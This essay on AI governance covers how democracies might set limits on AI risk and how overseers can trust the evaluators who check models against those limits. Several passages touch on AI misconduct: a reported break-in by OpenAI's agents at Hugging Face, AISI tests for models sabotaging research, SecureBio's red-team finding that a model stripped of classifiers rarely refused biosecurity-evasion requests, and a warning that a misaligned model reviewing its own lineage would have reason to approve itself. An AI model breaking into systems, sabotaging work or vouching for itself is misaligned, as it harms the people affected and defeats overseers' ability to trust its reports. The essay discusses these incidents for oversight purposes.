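Even if a government knew exactly how much harm to expect from AI, it would still have to decide how much to allow. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found no figure for acceptable risk in the main rules on AI: the EU's AI Act, the voluntary framework from the American standards agency NIST, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. In practice, AI companies set their own thresholds.

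### The argument for deliberable units

The argument for stating limits on AI risk in a unit that citizens can discuss runs as follows:

1. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgment.
2. In a democracy, such judgments belong to the public and its representatives.
3. People cannot make a judgment in a unit that they cannot discuss.
4. So the limits should be in a unit that they can discuss, such as deaths or money lost.

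Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgment. Levy and Perl compare it to setting a speed limit, where a government accepts some road deaths in return for faster travel. Traffic engineers can estimate how many people a higher limit would kill and how many hours it would save, but not how many hours are worth a life. An economist could calculate a limit from costs and benefits, but only after somebody had chosen a price for a life. Facts still matter, since few people would tolerate even a small risk that a company could remove for almost nothing.

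The idea that the public should decide how much risk is acceptable has a long history in engineering. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis, thought that technologists in a democracy should only measure the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on his work to accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of setting risk limits that elected bodies should set. They also claim that American safety limits for older technologies came largely from broad democratic deliberation. This is doubtful, because their own example is a limit for nuclear power that Starr himself recommended.

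A national vote also leaves out many of the people at risk. Most companies that build the most advanced models are in the United States and China, but an engineered virus would spread beyond their borders. Within one country, a majority could accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority. Public control over the limit therefore has to respect individual rights and give other countries some say.

The claim about units is the weakest part of the argument, because voters delegate technical limits all the time. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes how European meat inspectors look for bacteria such as salmonella. Shoppers who know nothing about the tests still eat the meat. Few air passengers have heard of the rule that limits a catastrophic failure to one in a billion flight-hours.

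But aviation regulators derived that number from the accident rate, which passengers do understand. Airliners were having roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one accident caused by system failure per ten million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

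Delegation works in aviation partly because the experts started from a crash rate that anyone can discuss, and partly because crashes make the news. If the limit were too loose, voters would find out and could demand a stricter one. The worst AI risks have no accident rate to start from, and the public might not learn that a limit was too loose until a catastrophe happened. The argument still allows technical units, as long as legislators set the underlying limit in terms they can debate.

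### Setting the limit before the test

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage procedure. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. Then testers measure the system's failure rate and certify the system only if they can show that the rate is within the limit.

Their example is the camera system that tells a car when to brake for a pedestrian. Testing it would involve these steps:

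1. The testers collect images in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian.
2. They alter each image at random, within the agreed range, to imitate glare, a scratched lens or an ageing sensor.
3. For each altered image, they record how much confidence the system places in its best wrong answer.
4. If these scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a standard mathematical adjustment, they use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
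5. They average the results for all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

The test requires no access to the model's internals, so a regulator with few specialists could have someone else repeat it. Setting the limit before testing also stops a company from choosing a threshold to fit its results. Levy and Perl want the authority to publish the limit and the reasons for it, so that the people affected can contest it. They call for public deliberation on failure rates, which they say no major jurisdiction has begun. Such deliberation may be difficult, because AI is moving into work such as emergency triage, where people used to rely on instinct and society never agreed on an acceptable failure rate.

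The procedure is more convincing as a division of labour than as a test. For the braking system, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. To calculate the margin for sampling error they use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. At 99% confidence, the number of images the testers need is

*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*²),

where *t* is the margin. A margin of one in 1,000 takes about 2.3 million images, which is practical. A margin of one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, and at a million images a second the test would last roughly 73,000 years. Levy and Perl point out that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give this result, and they leave the certification of a real system to future work.

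The public would also have to know that the limit is per hour, while the test measures failures per image. A camera that checks ten images a second checks 36,000 an hour, so one failure in a billion images would mean one misread image about every 28,000 hours. A single misread image may not cause a crash, but this rate is still far higher than one failure in a billion hours.

Frontier models are harder to certify than cameras. When testers add random typing errors to the text given to a language model, the scores often do not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. The method also covers only accidental failures, so it could not support the claim in a cyber-misuse safety case, which concerns deliberate attacks.

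### Value judgments inside the test

*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to doubt the proposal's assumption that the value judgments are finished when testing starts. Besides setting the acceptable level of risk, somebody has to decide what "fairness" or "privacy" means, which metric represents it, how to combine different harms into one figure and what to do when two values conflict. Orwat and colleagues studied the draft EU AI Act, which spread these choices among many actors, and warned that the result could lack democratic legitimacy.

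The way results are combined affects who bears the risk, even though it sounds like a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a legislature allows a braking system to miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and that one pedestrian in 100 uses a wheelchair. The system could miss one in 20 wheelchair users and one in 2,000 other pedestrians and still pass, because its overall rate would be just under one in 1,000. Wheelchair users would be 100 times as likely to be missed as everyone else. Levy and Perl weight each condition by how often it occurs, so their average can also hide a high failure rate in a rare condition, and they leave fairness to other rules. The legislature would have to specify whether its limit applied to the average or to each group.

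People also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. If an employer had always disciplined people unfairly, software that copied those decisions perfectly could score 100% for accuracy, and an engineer might record no failures where a worker would see dozens.

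Choosing the range of test conditions involves a similar decision. Levy and Perl accept this and want regulators and developers to set the range together. But if the scores do not follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl allow testers to narrow the range until the scores do, and to mark the excluded conditions as uncertified. If scores from heavy rain at night did not fit the curve, the certificate might cover every condition except the one that worried the public most. The label would disclose the omission, but the testers would still have changed what the authority decided. Testers should have to get the authority's approval for the narrower range, which would turn the two stages into a repeated exchange.

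### The Commons committee and the Prime Minister

British legislators have reached a similar view of who should decide. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". Others include the lack of independent checks on safety claims and the lack of any power to halt a release.

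The members concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from research institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute has no law to enforce, and the committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A legal limit would give the government a reason to act on the institute's findings.

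Twelve days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a limit in words. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his call for countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the committee's report had set out many of the principles Burnham took up.

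Anyone can discuss this principle, but regulators could not yet enforce it. They would need to know whether humans lost control when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or whether control is lost only when nobody can shut a system down. The word "always" also seems to allow no risk, a standard that no other industry meets. Ministers would have to say either which activities the principle forbids or what chance of losing control they would tolerate.

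### Sizewell B and the tolerability of risk

Britain dealt with a comparable problem in the 1980s, when the state-owned electricity board wanted to build a new type of reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, held a public inquiry that sat for 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985. Objectors questioned the board's experts in public, though the government refused to pay the objectors' costs.

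Layfield recommended that the board build the station, Sizewell B. But he found that the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that Parliament was best placed to represent it. He also thought HSE, the workplace safety regulator, should publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. He preferred "tolerable" to "acceptable" because people often put up with a risk reluctantly.

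HSE published its answer in 1988 as *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* and invited comments. Another public inquiry, into a reactor planned for Hinkley Point in Somerset, discussed the document, and HSE issued a revised edition in 1992. It expressed each level as one person's yearly chance of death and compared it with more familiar dangers.

| Yearly chance of death | HSE's use of the figure | A familiar risk of similar size at the time |
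|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should ordinarily face | Work in the more dangerous jobs in industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | Death in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | Death at work in the safest parts of industry |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | Death in a gas fire or explosion at home |

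A company whose risk falls between the limit and the broadly acceptable level must keep reducing it until the cost of further reductions is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The public could therefore debate where a risk becomes intolerable, where it becomes too small to worry about, and how hard a company must try to reduce a risk in between, without having to agree on a single number.

The comparisons in the table also make errors easier to notice. Starr's upper limit for nuclear power was the same as HSE's limit for the public, one in 10,000. Khlaaf and Myers West quote his lower target as "10⁻⁸ (0.1 deaths/yr/million)", but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million, so one of the two figures is wrong by a factor of ten. Few readers would notice that error, but many more would object if told that as many people died in gas explosions as at work.

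The comparisons are open to dispute, because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while people who live near a reactor may not have chosen the risk. HSE's officials also set the limits themselves, and the public and its representatives only commented on them. Still, this process was far more open than letting the electricity board set them.

A limit on each person's risk does not deal with very large accidents, because a plant could expose every neighbour to only a tiny risk and still be capable of killing thousands at once. In 2001 HSE added a limit for such events, which treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its likelihood is above one in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 uses almost the same number of casualties to define catastrophic AI risk but sets no matching frequency. A legislature that wanted to add one could start by debating whether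 one in 5,000 a year is right for AI.

### What Australians said they would accept

The best survey evidence on how much AI risk the public will accept comes from Australia. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

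That 94% is weaker evidence than it looks. Flying is famous for its safety, and a question about whether AI should match it doesn't mention what people would have to give up. The standard is also hard to apply. Noetel puts aviation's risk of death at one in 30 million per flight, but chatbots have no equivalent of a flight. A respondent could have meant that AI should rarely kill anyone, or that the government should regulate it strictly.

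Noetel then compares aviation with experts' forecasts about AI and finds AI at least 4,000 times riskier. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, while forecasters with good track records put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. The article doesn't show how the figure of 4,000 was calculated, but it may come from the opening lines, which liken the danger to five Dreamliner crashes a day. If each aircraft carried about 330 people, roughly 600,000 would die each year, which is 4,000 times 150.

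The multiple depends heavily on how many people die in a "catastrophe". The table uses the lowest forecast, 2%, spread evenly over 75 years.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Average deaths a year | Multiple of aviation deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2,700 | 18 |
| One person in ten | 213,000 | 1,400 |
| Everyone | 2.1 million | 14,000 |

The comparison also sets a count of deaths from air crashes against an opinion about something that has never happened, and the forecasts cannot support a figure as precise as 4,000. A fair summary would be that some experts fear a disaster far worse than anything in aviation, and that most of the public would find even their lowest estimate intolerable if it were right.

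HSE's figures give a more useful comparison because they separate the risk to each person from the size of the event. A 2% chance over 75 years is about one in 3,750 a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would also be each person's yearly chance of dying from it, nearly three times HSE's limit for the public. If it killed one person in ten, each person's risk would be one in 37,500 a year, which is within the limit. But a one-in-3,750 yearly chance of 800 million deaths would still break HSE's rule for large accidents, under which 50 deaths are intolerable even at a lower likelihood.

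Noetel's respondents also answered questions about trade-offs, which are more informative. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If most of the other half would accept that bargain, many of them must also have asked for airline-level safety, because only 6% of respondents did not. A 1% risk is 300,000 times the risk of a single flight. People may not have connected the two questions, or they may tolerate much more risk when the benefit is large. A survey can't distinguish these explanations, but a group with time to talk could discuss the mismatch and revise its answers.

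An earlier round of the survey had a similar problem with its wording. According to *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, about a third of respondents thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. A legislator cannot turn that answer into a risk limit without knowing what probability the respondents had in mind.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

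In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people at random, give them evidence and expert testimony, and ask them to discuss a question for several days before reaching conclusions. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the first national assembly on AI in the United States, which Zhang's team organised. Forty adults from 21 states met by video over eight days. Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists explained how AI systems work, how governments regulate them, and how developers build them from search histories, health records, pictures of faces and administrative data.

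The participants recognised trade-offs, such as that between better medical diagnosis and the danger of errors or discrimination. Most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to determine who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. They also agreed that a system that violates people's human or civil rights does serious harm even if it is "technically correct". This is directly relevant to Levy and Perl's proposal because the participants were defining what counts as failure, which engineers might have assumed was their job.

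By the end, nearly all the participants felt informed enough to explain to someone what AI is and does. This is encouraging, but it is a self-assessment reported by an organiser, and Zhang gives no before-and-after test results. She also does not report any law or official decision that resulted.

AI companies have run larger exercises. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised OpenAI on one of them, reviews several in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She strongly supports public deliberation but is disappointed by how little the companies have done with the results.

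| Exercise | Participants | Method | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI | 40 Americans | Eight days of video meetings with expert witnesses | Benefits, risks and responsibility |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Online discussions in small groups | Harassment in virtual reality |
| Meta's Community Forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | Organised deliberation | Chatbots' transparency, cultural sensitivity and data retention |
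| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Collecting principles for a model to follow | How an AI model should behave |

Anthropic's exercise had the clearest result. The company trained a model on the public's principles and found it less biased in some areas than one trained on principles written by staff. But a small internal team wrote the new principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and from the model itself. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public input, but Landemore writes that the programme fell far short of what the company's reach could have supported.

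As Zhang and Landemore describe them, none of these exercises asked people to set a level of catastrophic risk. They show that citizens can discuss AI sensibly and agree on some principles, but not that they can agree on a figure like HSE's one in 10,000. The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, perhaps the best-known assembly of this kind, didn't choose their target either. The French government had already set it when it asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% by 2030.

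Researchers could test whether the wording of a risk affects the limit citizens choose by giving several assemblies the same question about an AI model, along with HSE's two boundaries and a list of familiar risks. Half of the assemblies would see each risk per year and half would see it over an 80-year lifetime, where one in 10,000 a year becomes about 0.8%. If both groups chose similar limits, that would be good evidence that people were judging the risk itself. If one group accepted ten times as much danger as the other, much of the decision would have depended on the wording.

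Landemore wants to go much further, with a worldwide consultation in three tiers. AI systems would first question hundreds of millions of people through AI companies' chatbots and draft a statement of what AI should and should never do. Participants in live online discussions would then revise the draft. If there was time, national assemblies and then a global one would take over. She acknowledges that language models do not summarise opinion neutrally, and that their answers can be more extreme than the average person's views in any country surveyed. Another problem is that companies would be running a consultation on the limits that apply to them, through products they control, and would have an interest in how the questions were worded.

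There is also limited evidence that public involvement increases trust. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after officials introduced new ways for citizens to take part. Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the start of the pandemic well, so public participation probably explains only part of the increase.

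### Which decisions suit an assembly

Rose would have the public set values and priorities and experts decide how to act on them. In AI safety, citizens could usefully take part before and after an emergency, but rarely during one.

| Task | Suitable for an assembly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which harms matter and how much risk to tolerate | Yes | The answer depends on values, and there is usually time to discuss it |
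| Setting limits on emergency powers in advance | Yes | Officials can then act quickly within limits that the public has accepted |
| Finding the cause of an incident | No | It takes specialist skills, speed and sometimes secret information |
| Reviewing afterwards whether officials and companies acted properly | Yes | Participants can compare what happened with rules agreed beforehand |

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the timing matters. Before it happened, an assembly of forty randomly chosen people could have considered whether a regulator should be able to switch off a company's agents on suspicion alone, for how long, and who should compensate customers if the suspicion proved wrong. A year later, another assembly could have judged whether the regulator had kept to those terms. Neither assembly could have worked out how OpenAI's agents got in, and publishing the technical details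 for them to study might have helped other attackers.

A limit set in advance would also help the outside evaluators whom AI companies have promised to admit. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue that companies and countries might slow down together if each trusted the others to do so. Evaluators hired by the companies cannot provide that trust if they measure risks against thresholds the companies wrote. Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help build that trust. The assembly would have moral authority at most, since voters could not remove its members and neither the US nor the Chinese government would have to obey it.

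National assemblies have a similar weakness on a smaller scale. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should study lasting democratic publics instead of focusing on randomly chosen groups. An assembly breaks up after a few days or months, while companies can lobby against its conclusions for years. Parties, unions and campaign groups are less representative than a random sample, but they will still exist if a minister later wants to relax the limit.

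An assembly is therefore more useful as an adviser to Parliament than as a substitute for it. Layfield's inquiry had no power to set a limit either, but HSE had to respond to his recommendation in public. Parliament could similarly give ministers a deadline to accept an assembly's proposed limit or explain publicly why they had chosen another. It could then hold a vote, so that MPs would have to defend a particular level of risk to their constituents.

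## Can overseers rely on others to interpret the evidence for them?

Once a parliament has set a limit on AI risk, somebody has to work out whether a particular model is within it. Few ministers, judges or board members can do that themselves, so they accept someone else's reading of the evidence. Ministers already approve vaccines and bridges this way, without being able to check a clinical trial or a stress calculation. But to decide which specialist to trust, they need reasons that a non-specialist can assess.

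### What makes trust reasonable

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that a layperson who cannot follow two experts' arguments can still ask what each expert stands to gain, how often each has been right before, and whether other experts agree. With AI, it also matters how much of the system the developer let the expert examine and what the expert would lose by getting it wrong.

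Independence matters because a company decides how to present its own results. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first listed the model's hallucination rate (how often it states false information as fact) as 4.2%. By 5:20 that afternoon the figure was 2%, and the previous model's rate had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. That may well be true, but the changes took Astra's rate from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth. Fortune could trace them because an internet archive had saved the earlier versions.

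Overseers can judge an expert by their track record only if somebody can compare the expert's past judgments with what happened. That will soon be possible for an evaluator's predictions of the next model's test scores, but it may never be possible for estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

Agreement among experts is good evidence if they reached their views independently. Goldman pointed out that followers add little evidence for a guru's opinion by repeating it. Overseers should therefore want to see where the experts disagreed, and be a little suspicious of a report that shows no disagreement.

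Penalties give advisers a reason to be careful. The independent adviser for the Nimrod aircraft signed off the safety case without reading the reports, and might have read them if its licence had been at stake. Penalties should cover careless false alarms as well as missed dangers, or advisers will protect themselves by calling everything dangerous.

### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and it sells nothing, so it is independent of AI companies. It is less independent of ministers because it belongs to the department that also promotes Britain's technology industry.

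AISI is good at stating the limits of its results. It uses one of the two sentences in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) to explain that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show how the models perform in public use. A minister who read only the abstract would still know the most important condition of the test.

AISI's weak point is that it depends on companies for access to their models. As part of an "ongoing collaboration" with Anthropic, it tested three of the company's models, one of them before release, for signs that they would sabotage research while working as assistants in an AI company. A company can withdraw from a collaboration, and Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access first. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish harsh findings,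 even if nobody asks it to hold back. A legal right of access would remove that pressure and help put into practice the Commons committee's call for independent checks on safety claims.

### Outside evaluators

Private groups also test models before release, and sometimes a company changes its product as a result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI uses two layers of protection against biological misuse. The model should refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers provide a second check. SecureBio received several versions of the model, including one with the biological classifiers switched off and one with neither layer.

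With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had behaved better under similar conditions. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

SecureBio could find this fault only because it had more than public access. Versions with the full public safeguards refused throughout, so an evaluator with only the public product would have seen no problem. A company that relied on the second layer alone would have had no protection if an attacker got past it.

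SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. It published its findings on 2 December. OpenAI could act on them before the release, but a legislator who relied on the public report could not have read it until two weeks after the release.

METR, which is funded mainly by donations, has shown that it will contradict a company in public. It concluded that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its claim about automated research. A legislator who could not judge the argument would at least learn that qualified people disputed it. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic addressed the criticism, because METR's review of the next edition covered the chapter on misalignment instead of the section on automated research. Evaluators could fix this by starting each review with a list of their earlier criticisms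 and the company's response to each.

Anthropic could have vetoed the second review, though it did not. Any company with a veto could allow only the reviews it liked, which would give readers a flattering picture even if every evaluator was honest. Evaluators should therefore announce each review before they know its result, so that overseers can ask why if the review never appears.

### California's assessors and auditors

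California has tried to make outside assessments more dependable with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on the same day, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The State Assembly had passed it by 67 votes to six, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

California's SB 813 sets up a scheme for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says these organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. The state's Government Operations Agency will run the scheme from 1 January 2027 and convene working groups to help identify safety standards.

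The scheme is voluntary, so a company with weak evidence can opt out. That may matter less if most of its competitors take part, because a legislator could then ask why it hadn't. The yearly audits required in Illinois may create more demand for such organizations than SB 813 does.

An overseer would also have to find out what the assessors had assessed. McNerney's office describes assessments of safety risks, while CIO Dive describes assessments of compliance with state law. SB 53 does not limit how dangerous a model may be, so a company could comply with it and still release a model that most people would think too risky. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes a plan to keep the two apart. A state commission would have written one set of standards for meeting the law's requirements and another for systems that went well beyond them. Separate standards like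 these would help a lay reader, who might otherwise take any certificate as proof of safety.

California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early version, explains that the bill would set minimum standards for AI audits under any state law. Before the bill passed, the tracking service BillTrack50 reported that auditors could not take a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and that people could report misconduct by auditors. Another tracking service, LegiPlex, reported that auditors would submit their detailed reports to the company they had audited. A legislator would then see a report only if the company shared it or another law required publication.

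The rule about jobs addresses a real difficulty, because few people understand frontier AI and the companies want to hire them. The Carnegie Endowment's report on putting SB 53 into practice, by Ziosi and 12 co-writers, recommends that governments verify what companies claim about their own safety. By the time it was published, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had joined the Californian office that receives companies' incident reports, and one of its advisers had moved to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and there is no sign that they affected its contents. But overseers may have trouble finding a qualified adviser with no past or future connection to an AI company.

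### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a more ambitious, five-part solution to two problems they think governments face with AI. Legislators cannot turn their goals into technical rules quickly enough, and if they leave the rules to industry, unelected people make choices about values.

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
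2. Private firms apply for licences to regulate, and have to show that they can achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations. It might also build its own AI tools, for example to sample a bank's transactions automatically.
5. The government audits the regulators and makes sure they compete with each other.

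This plan makes the overseer's job much easier. A legislator debates how many fraudulent transactions or accidents to allow, then reads whether the regulators stayed within that limit, and never has to interpret a technical test. Hadfield and Clark also expect competition to produce better methods of regulation, which they think governments are unlikely to develop themselves.

Companies would pay for their own regulation and choose the firm that does it, so they may look for a lenient one. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the customers. Hadfield and Clark answer that a regulator that failed to deliver the outcome would lose its licence. This is convincing for bank fraud, because the government can count the frauds and compare regulators.

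A regulator's track record is much less convincing evidence when the risk is a catastrophe. Suppose a legislature allows a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. A regulator that keeps its companies within that limit has about a 99% chance of going ten years without one. A careless regulator that lets the risk grow tenfold still has about a 90% chance. After a decade, both regulators would probably have spotless records, and the government would renew both licences.

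Governments would need another way to judge regulators of the most dangerous systems. They could plant serious flaws in a practice safety case and see which regulators found them. Murray and colleagues tested an expert reviewer this way, by planting false probabilities in the material they sent. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model will not suit every situation, and it may need a test like this when the risk is catastrophic.

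### Advisers who work for the legislature

A legislature can also employ its own staff to interpret evidence. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, governed by a board with equal numbers from each party. Its reports usually compared policy options without recommending one. Britain's Parliament still has a smaller body of this kind, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which writes briefings a few pages long.

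Advisers like these know which decision their readers face, and no AI company pays them. They would probably have no access to unreleased models, so they would rely on what institutes, evaluators and companies published. An adviser could still help a committee by explaining in ten minutes that AISI had switched off the safeguards for its test, that METR disputed the company's reasoning, and that the company had not yet replied.

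Expert advisory bodies are vulnerable because the people they advise can abolish them. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has not revived it.

| Interpreter | Who pays | Who chooses | What the overseer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as AISI | Taxpayers | The government, though companies can refuse access | Published test results |
| Private evaluator, such as METR or SecureBio | Donors, or sometimes the company | The company decides whom to admit | A public report, often after release |
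| Assessor under SB 813 | Probably the company | The company, if it wants an assessment | The assessment, if somebody publishes it |
| Licensed private regulator | The company | The company, from the government's list | Whether the regulator achieved the required outcome |
| Legislature's own advisers | Taxpayers | The legislature | A short briefing on other people's evidence |

None of these interpreters satisfies every condition. An overseer who can consult two with different weaknesses, such as a government institute and a private evaluator, has better grounds for trust than one who relies on either alone.

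### Can AI systems judge the evidence?

Since qualified people are scarce, an official may ask an AI model whether the argument in a 186-page risk report is sound. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, judging proposals for AI safety research. Much of this research concerns future systems, so no experiment can quickly show which proposal is better. Many claims in a safety case can't be quickly tested by experiment either.

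Baig and colleagues had a model write the proposals. Safety researchers each scored them from 1 to 5 alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and where the researchers felt strongly confident. They estimated that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

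The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. That is only slightly better than tossing a coin. Most other models were close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at the time on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, the test cannot reliably rank one model above another.

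Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those are among the 92, as they seem to be, it got only about four of the remaining 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that the gap arises because models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was given. Officials should worry about a similar error in a model that reviews safety cases, because a safety case can address every item a regulator asked about and still be wrong.

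The comparison with humans is not quite fair. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments with each other, while the models could not. One of the test's creators agreed that it would be more accurate to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, and added that Fable 5 improved with more computing power for reasoning, though other models did not.

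Human researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident. An overseer who asks one expert for a quick opinion may therefore get little more than a guess. The overseer would do better to have two experts argue and then ask each what they still believe.

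A model's work is easier to assess when there is something to check it against. *TasteVal* (2026), for example, compares AI systems with human experts at experimental research, using tasks that experts have attempted themselves. Officials have no similar way to check a model's verdict on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They could reasonably use a model to recalculate a table, or to find test results in the body of a system card that its overview leaves out, because they can check that work against the document.

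The wording of the prompt can also change the verdict. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' judgments of research proposals with those of experts. Under an ordinary prompt, an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, recognised all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. Under a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. If an official gave this model 50 sound and 50 unsound proposals, it would pass about 47 of the unsound ones under the ordinary prompt. Under the aggressive prompt, it would pass about 22 unsound ones and reject about 13 sound ones. Newer models may well do better, but whoever writes the prompt will still be trading one kind of error against the other, and may be a junior official who does not realise they are making that choice.

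### Panels of models, and models that review their makers

Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts to estimate probabilities in a safety case, and Murray and colleagues did the same for cybercrime. The procedure is cheap and easy to repeat, but the panel's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose five experts are each wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. If one model plays all five experts and makes the same mistake in each role, the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time. The extra answers then add no evidence, just as followers who repeat a guru's opinion add none in Goldman's example.

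Using models from several companies would help, though they may have learned from much of the same text. A better safeguard is to test the panel on questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how many ransomware attacks there will be next quarter, and to publish its record.

A reviewer is even less independent when it is a model built by the company under review. Claude's review in Anthropic's August risk report concerned misalignment in models like Claude. The review may have found mistakes, which people can verify. But an overseer should give no weight to its approval, since a misaligned model would have a strong reason to approve.

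### Summaries that persuade without informing

Officials are more likely to ask AI for a summary than for a verdict. In early 2024, Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, had staff and an AI model, Llama 2, summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who didn't know which summaries were which gave the human ones 81% of the marks and the AI ones 47%. They found that the AI summaries often missed emphasis and context. Llama 2 is long out of date and a current model would probably do much better, so the score is of little use now.

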